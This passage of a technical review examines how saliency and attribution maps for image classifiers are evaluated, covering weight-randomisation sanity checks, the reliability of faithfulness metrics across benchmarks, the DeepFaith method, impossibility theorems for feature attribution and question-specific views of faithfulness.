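Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test in two ways. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) averages each map over about 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomises the layers from the bottom up. With the noise reduced, gradient-based methods looked less sensitive, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, while guided backpropagation and the $z^+$-rule were barely affected. The change was modest. On VGG-16, the largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34.

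Efficient MPRT does without a similarity measure. It sorts the scores of a map into bins, calculates the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and compares the map $e$ of the trained network with the map $\hat e$ of a completely random one:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)} .$$

If 90% of the pixels in the original map fall into one bin and 10% into another, the entropy is 0.33. If the random network's map splits them evenly, the entropy is 0.69 and $q$ is about 1.1. The measure is based on the idea that a faithful map should become more disordered when the network is randomised.

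Under this test, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order. In some settings, LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below random scores. The reversal is hard to interpret because a histogram does not record where the scores are. A map whose highlight moved from a dog to a cat would keep the same histogram and score zero despite the change. The test also randomises the whole network, so it cannot reveal that a map is insensitive to the head.

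Hedström and colleagues also scored how reliable each test was when they disturbed the images or the weights, with 1 as the ideal score. The original test was never the best of the three in 16 comparisons, but many differences were small, and all the scores were between 0.52 and 0.74. The maps from every attribution method they examined changed to some degree, so all the methods pass if any change is enough. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still gave guided backpropagation as their example of a failed sanity check, which is fair for the last layers but too sweeping for the whole network.

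### What a failure and a pass allow one to conclude

A failure is informative if randomising the layers changed the class scores, the comparison kept the signs, and the images contained more than one thing to mark. The map then cannot explain what those layers contribute. If they include the classifier head, the map cannot show why the network chose one class over another, though it may still show which patterns the early layers respond to. Sixt and colleagues mention maps of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local, low-level features may be enough. A failure under shuffled labels means something similar. In an example from Adebayo and colleagues, a map of a CT scan that stays the same after training on random diagnoses explains nothing about how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

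A pass shows at most that the weights affect the map, not that they affect it in the right way. Grad-CAM passed both original tests, but in the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues it marked parts of the image that could not influence the output. If a method uses random sampling, a pass may not even show that the map depends on the weights, because two runs on the same network can produce different maps. Running the method twice on the trained network would reveal this variation.

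For a map at a given layer, the most useful version of the test is to randomise only the layers above it, confirm that the class scores have changed, and compare the signed maps from before and after. Comparing maps from two different randomisations of those layers shows how similar the maps would be without any learned information about the class. The layers below need a separate test, because randomising them changes the activations, which can change the map even if it is insensitive to the layers above.

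## Whether the tests agree, and whether any test could settle the question

People choosing an attribution method usually want a ranking, but the published rankings conflict. The scores may be noisy, or the tests may measure different things, so several groups have evaluated the tests themselves.

Psychological testing distinguishes between reliability and validity. A score is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Nobody can check validity directly without the true map, but they can still check reliability. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) calls reliability a necessary condition for validity, so an unreliable score can't be valid, though a reliable one may still measure the wrong thing.

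### Agreement between images

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy. They made maps for all 10,000 test images with four attribution methods and with an edge detector, which ignores the model. They scored every map in three ways. Two were removal tests that replaced up to 100 pixels, one starting with the most relevant and the other with the least relevant. The third replaced pixels one at a time and correlated each pixel's attribution with the resulting drop in the model's confidence.

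They treated each image as a judge who ranks the five methods, and measured how well the judges agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. $\alpha$ is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable.

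| Score | $\alpha$, pixels replaced with mean colour | $\alpha$, pixels replaced with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant pixels first | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Least relevant pixels first | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Even the best value, 0.48, means that the rankings differed from image to image about half as much as random rankings would. Excluding the edge detector, which ranked in a similar position for most images, lowered the value to 0.37.

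Benchmark averages still have value, because with 10,000 images their margins of error were very narrow. But a user looks at one image at a time, and the method with the best average may not be the best for that image. Some of the disagreement may also reflect real differences in how well a method suits different images, which alpha cannot separate from noise.

Changing the order of removal also reversed the ranking. Input×Gradient and SHAP did best when the most relevant pixels were removed first. When the least relevant were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, did best and Input×Gradient came last. The edge detector's success shows that the test failed. Tomsett and colleagues explain that the detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and that repainting those areas with the mean colour removes little information.

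For each method, the drops in the two removal orders were positively correlated across images, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.77. A large drop is good in one order and bad in the other, so a map that scored well on an image in one test tended to score badly on it in the other. This is probably because some images are easy to disrupt whatever one removes. Taking the difference between the two curves, as Blücher and colleagues propose, should cancel part of this effect.

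Tomsett and colleagues used one small network and images of 32×32 pixels. They present their results as proof that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

### Small disturbances and large ones

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, check that a score hardly changes after a disturbance so small that the model's prediction stays the same, and that it changes clearly after one large enough to alter the predicted class. Their software, MetaQuantus, disturbs either the image, by adding noise, or the model, by multiplying its weights by random numbers. It compares the scores and rankings before and after each disturbance and averages the results into one number between 0 and 1.

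The table shows some of the ImageNet results. Where it gives two figures, one comes from disturbing the images and the other from disturbing the weights.

| Score | Overall | Share of ranks kept after a small disturbance | Share of maps that scored worse after a large one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping (removal test) | 0.70 | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.57, 0.86 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.55 |
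| Pointing game | 0.54 | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.20, 0.03 |
| Share of the map on the object | 0.58 | 0.75, 0.77 | 0.57, 0.36 |
| Weight randomisation | 0.70 | 0.97, 0.95 | 0.72, 0.54 |

Faithfulness correlation compares the total attribution of sets of pixels with the effect of removing them. Its ranking of the experiment's three attribution methods was no more stable than chance, which would leave each method in the same rank a third of the time.

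The pointing game, by contrast, gave a very stable ranking but barely reacted when the researchers severely disrupted the image or the model. Hedström and colleagues suspect that the objects are too large, so that even a scattered map often peaks on one. Consistent with this, the localisation scores reacted more on a dataset with smaller boxes. Part of the weak reaction is also built into the test, because a map that already missed the object cannot score any lower after the disruption.

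The second requirement is open to doubt, though. A network with scrambled weights still computes something, and a map can describe that computation faithfully. The map may get a worse pixel-flipping score on such a network only because the probability of the original class is already low and can't fall much further. The researchers warn that a reliable score is not necessarily valid.

### Seventeen methods and twenty scores

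*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that covers many more methods and scores. It applies 17 attribution methods to images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, using three datasets and three networks for each type of data, and evaluates the maps with 20 scores. Eleven of the scores concern faithfulness, and nearly all of those are variants of the removal test. The table shows how some of the methods ranked on image data, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst).

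| Method | Pixel flipping | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| LRP | 14 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 5 | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Kernel SHAP | 15 | 16 | 16 | 11 | 8 |

Sufficiency checks whether images with similar maps receive the same prediction. This differs from testing the effect of removing pixels, so it is not surprising that the rankings differ. The disagreement among the removal tests is harder to explain. Pixel flipping and deletion both remove the highest-scoring pixels first, yet Chefer and colleagues' method ranked first on one and sixth on the other. Part of this gap may arise because that method runs only on transformers, while most of the others also ran on convolutional networks.

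Klein and colleagues also tested whether the scores agreed on a method's rank more than random numbers would. The scores usually did for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and one other method, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, Input×Gradient, ScoreCAM and DeepLIFT. The scores disagreed by a similar amount for all networks and datasets, so switching to another model would not avoid this.

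They propose using many scores and reporting both the average rank and its spread. On this basis, they recommend starting with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. But most of the benchmark's faithfulness scores come from removal tests, and it includes no localisation scores or known-answer tests. A high average rank therefore mostly means that a method does well when researchers delete pixels.

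The rankings usually carried over from one network to another, but less so for Grad-CAM and its relatives. Klein and colleagues suspect that the last layers of different networks hold different kinds of information, and they suggest averaging the maps of several hidden layers. Wall and colleagues got poor results from averaging the layers of an EfficientNet-B0, so that advice does not suit every network.

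### Removal against localisation

Removal and localisation scores sometimes rank maps differently. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues recently added a second, finer layer to their map for brain scans, its pointing game score improved greatly but its deletion score got worse.

The pointing game result means that the highest point of the map fell inside the annotated tumour more often, which is useful for finding tumours. The deletion result means that deleting pixels in the new order lowered the network's confidence more slowly, which is evidence about what the network relied on. Both can be true if the network also used tissue around the tumour. The pointing game result therefore cannot overrule the deletion result on faithfulness, but the deletion result is not decisive either, because the missing tissue may itself disrupt the network.

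### Ninety states of three networks

Scores may also change as a network learns. Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, trained a VGG16, a ResNet50 and a ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional design, on each of three sets of 80 ImageNet classes. They saved each network at ten stages of training, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%, which gave 90 model states. For each state they evaluated both Grad-CAM, applied at the last convolutional layer, and CRAFT, which groups activations into concepts and then scores the concepts.

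Three tests of CRAFT's faithfulness gave different results. Faithfulness correlation showed no consistent trend as the networks became more accurate. Scores on a removal test and a version of ROAR both improved clearly for the ResNet50 and the ConvNeXt, but not for the VGG16. The researchers conclude that the more complex networks allow more faithful explanations. However, a more accurate network usually has more confidence and accuracy to lose, so both can fall further in these tests even if the explanations are no better. This cannot fully explain the results, because the VGG16 also became more accurate but its scores did not improve in the same way.

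The only faithfulness measure the researchers report for Grad-CAM is faithfulness correlation, which again showed no trend, so the study does not show that Grad-CAM maps become more faithful with training. Grad-CAM's randomisation results were zero or close to it at every stage. These results would be nearly perfect on the study's own scale, but the researchers decided that these tests do not suit Grad-CAM.

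The findings on stability should also be read with care, because the abstract and the detailed results disagree. According to the abstract, explanations of the ResNet50 and the ConvNeXt became less sensitive to small changes in the image as training progressed. In the detailed results, Grad-CAM's sensitivity rose strongly in the VGG16 and the ResNet50, and slightly and late in the ConvNeXt.

### A map trained on ten removal scores

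If removal scores conflict, one might look for a map that does well on all of them. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) write ten such scores in a common form. Four of them check whether the total attribution of a set of parts tracks the effect of removing that set. The other six, which include deletion and insertion, use only the order of the parts. The paper proves that if some map tracks removal effects optimally for every choice of sets, its ordering of the parts is also optimal for the other six scores.

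The theorem assumes that such a map exists, and often none does. According to the proof, whenever removing one set of parts has a smaller effect than removing another, its total attribution must also be smaller. Suppose a boat classifier adds 10 to the class score if it can see the hull or the sail, and 5 if it can see water:

| Parts removed | Drop in the class score |
|---|---|
| Sail | 0 |
| Water | 5 |
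| Hull and water | 5 |
| Hull and sail | 10 |

The first two rows require water to score higher than the sail. The last two rows both include the hull, so they require the sail to score higher than water. No map can satisfy both requirements. They conflict because the hull and the sail can substitute for each other, which is common in photographs.

When the effects of the parts simply add up, the ideal map exists. Guo and colleagues then have a good argument that the ten scores share this map as their target, and that the scores conflict because existing maps fall short of it in different ways. But the theorem assumes one fixed way of removing parts, so a map that is ideal when parts are replaced with grey patches need not be ideal when they are blurred.

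The paper also introduces DeepFaith, a neural network trained to produce such maps. The researchers first collect maps from existing methods and discard any that do badly on one of the ten scores. DeepFaith learns to imitate the remaining maps, and then to make its attributions track the effects of removal. On 12 combinations of model and dataset, its average rank across the ten scores was the best or tied for best.

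On a less favourable reading, the scores can no longer be used to judge a map trained on them. The researchers used the same ten scores to select the training maps and to rank the result. The high ranks show that the training worked, but the scores may reward something other than faithfulness. Jain and colleagues found that black patches can themselves mislead a network, so training a map on a score that uses them could lead it to highlight the patches that most confuse the network when blacked out.

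The two readings are compatible because the first concerns what the scores have in common and the second concerns what a good result proves. DeepFaith's results also suggest that it is far from a shared ideal. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, it scored 0.884 on one correlation measure and 0.026 on another, both on a scale from −1 to 1.

Another problem is that DeepFaith does not use the classifier after training, so randomising the classifier's weights would not change DeepFaith's maps. It predicts what a good map for an image would look like without using the calculation by which the classifier produced its output. An independent check would be to train DeepFaith on a network with blocked connections, such as the VGG16 of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, and see whether its maps leave blank the part of the image that the network cannot use.

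### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better scores may not be enough, because some questions cannot be answered from an attribution map. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. Here, a method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

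The theorem is about inferring from one input's score how the model behaves when that input changes a little. Four tiny ReLU networks, each with a single input, show the difficulty. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | If the input rises slightly above 2, the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | rises |
| $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | falls |
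| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | stays the same |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | rises |

Every complete method must give these scores, because there is only one input to receive the whole difference. The first three models have the same attribution but behave in three different ways near the input. The fourth has an attribution of zero, but its output still responds to the input. Each score correctly measures how much the output changed between the baseline and the input, but not how the output responds to small changes to the input.

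The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. For any attribution value and any behaviour near the input, there is a model that has both, under two conditions. The baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood of the input, and the model class must be able to combine any such local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

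Now suppose that someone uses the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let $p_1$ be the guaranteed probability of recognising the first behaviour when it is the true one, and $p_2$ the same for the second. Then

$$p_1 + p_2 \le 1 .$$

Flipping a coin achieves a sum of 1, which is what "no better than random guessing" refers to. The claim applies to the worst case over all models in the class, and only to inferring local behaviour from the attribution. It does not mean that the maps are random or that they mislead equally often in practice.

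Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average cases. For a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients, the attribution had the wrong sign with a probability between 25% and 50%. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in nearly all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing.

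The image result is weaker evidence about heatmaps than it seems, because the researchers tested single pixels, ten per image, whereas people look at whole regions of a map. The result does suggest that people should not give much weight to the score of one pixel.

The choice of layer affects whether the theorem applies, because the theorem concerns only the part of the network after that layer. For a pixel map, that part is the whole network, which is rich enough for the theorem to apply. For a map taken just before global average pooling, it is only a weighted sum, which is too simple a class for the theorem to cover. Each activation's score there is its weight times its value, apart from a constant. Since activations after a ReLU are never negative, a positive score shows that raising the activation would raise the class score. The map still does not show how changing the pixels would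 alter the activations.

A newer theorem concerns stability instead of local behaviour. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a computer-checked proof, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it orders every pair of features. Suppose that boats in the training data always have both a hull and a sail, and that two equally accurate networks rely on different ones. A faithful ranking puts the hull first for one network and the sail first for the other, so it cannot stay the same when someone retrains the model. The theorem is a reason not to treat agreement between retrained networks as a sign of faithfulness, but it is no objection to a map of one particular network.

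### Testing a narrow question directly

One can get around these theorems by changing the input and running the model again, rather than inferring its behaviour from a map. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for a precisely stated question, such as whether the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ when one feature varies within a given interval.

The proof needs a limit on how fast the output can change. With this limit, if the output moves by $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the interval, it must also move at least a little at nearby points. Suppose these points make up a tenth of the interval. A random trial misses them with probability 0.9, and 22 random trials all miss them with probability $0.9^{22} \approx 0.1$. So 22 runs of the model detect the effect about 90% of the time, and they never give a false positive.

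The number of model runs needed generally grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it would take about 20,000 runs to detect a 1% change in the output with over 90% probability, assuming the pixels vary by 5%. A photograph has far more pixels, so nobody could test every combination of them this way.

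In practice the questions can be much narrower. Lapuschkin and colleagues needed only a few runs of the model when they removed the copyright tag from a horse picture and pasted it onto a sports car. The dispute about fillings is also less serious for narrow questions. If someone asks what the model would predict with the tag blurred, blurring is part of the question, so the answer is correct. The dispute returns when they ask more broadly whether the model relies on the tag, since a different edit might give a different answer.

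The same approach works at a hidden layer. One can replace the activations in a cell of the final grid with stated values, run only the classifier head, and see how the class score changes. But a direct test requires a prior suspicion, and the suspicion about the tag came from the LRP maps. A map can be useful for suggesting what to test even if it is not a complete account of the prediction, as long as someone then runs the test.

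### One property, several, or one for each question

These disputes reflect different views of what faithfulness is. Guo and colleagues treat it as one property that a single map could maximise. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that their scores were not necessarily measuring the same underlying concept. Klein and colleagues take a middle position, holding that each score offers a different perspective on faithfulness and that the average rank shows the strong trends.

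The boat with a replaceable sail is evidence against the first view, because no single list of scores describes the effect of every removal, even if we know everything about the model. The second view fits the evidence better, but it doesn't determine which property a user should care about when the scores conflict.

A third view is that a map can be faithful only as an answer to a particular question. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, sort questions by whether they name an alternative ("Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" rather than just "Why a husky?") and by whether they concern a single class, such as husky, or a group, such as dogs.

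The right map can depend on the question, even for the same image and network. Suppose fur adds 10 to the scores of both "husky" and "malamute", while blue eyes add 3 to "husky" only. For "Why a husky?", a faithful map gives 10 to the fur and 3 to the eyes. For "Why a husky and not a malamute?", it gives 0 to the fur and 3 to the eyes, because the fur favours neither class. The first map scores better on a test that measures the husky score, since removing the fur lowers that score most. If the test instead measures the husky's lead over the malamute, the second map scores better, because the lead shrinks only when the eyes are removed.

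Elisha and colleagues propose four removal scores for such questions, and adapt the attribution methods to produce a map for the question being scored. The first score covers two classes, the second a class and the rest of its group, the third a whole group, and the fourth two groups. They tested these scores on two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. The table shows some results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, including two older scores. The IIA method accumulates attributions over several layers.

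| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | CDROP, an older contrastive score | New score: two classes | New score: one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 11.41 | 7.85 | 25.07 | 46.17 |
| ScoreCAM | 14.59 | 8.40 | 22.10 | 41.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.73 | 8.15 | 22.64 | 42.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18.45 | 7.54 | 13.48 | 27.64 |

IIA ranks first on deletion and on the new scores but third on CDROP. The researchers take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed, partly because its ranking does not match the focused look of IIA's maps. That argument is weak, since a map's looks are evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. Three of the paper's four authors also helped to develop IIA. The researchers have independent objections to CDROP, such as its treatment of maps with few zero values, but the ranking alone cannot show which score is right.

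The experiment also gives only limited support to the third view. On this network and dataset, the choice of question changed which map was right, but all four new scores ranked the methods in the same order. The case for the view rests mainly on examples like the husky. Maps of the raw class score and of the probability also address different questions, which fits the finding by Gairola and colleagues that two classification layers with identical probabilities can have very different LRP maps.

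This view seems the most convincing of the three, but it makes a bad map easy to excuse. When a method fails a test, its defenders can always reply that the map was meant for a different question. To prevent this, researchers have to state the question before they see the result, specifying the output to explain, any alternative class, the layer, and the change to the input they have in mind.

Some maps are wrong whatever question was asked. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' VGG16 cannot use part of the image, so a map that marks that part is wrong whether the question was about the husky, dogs in general, or the husky rather than the malamute.
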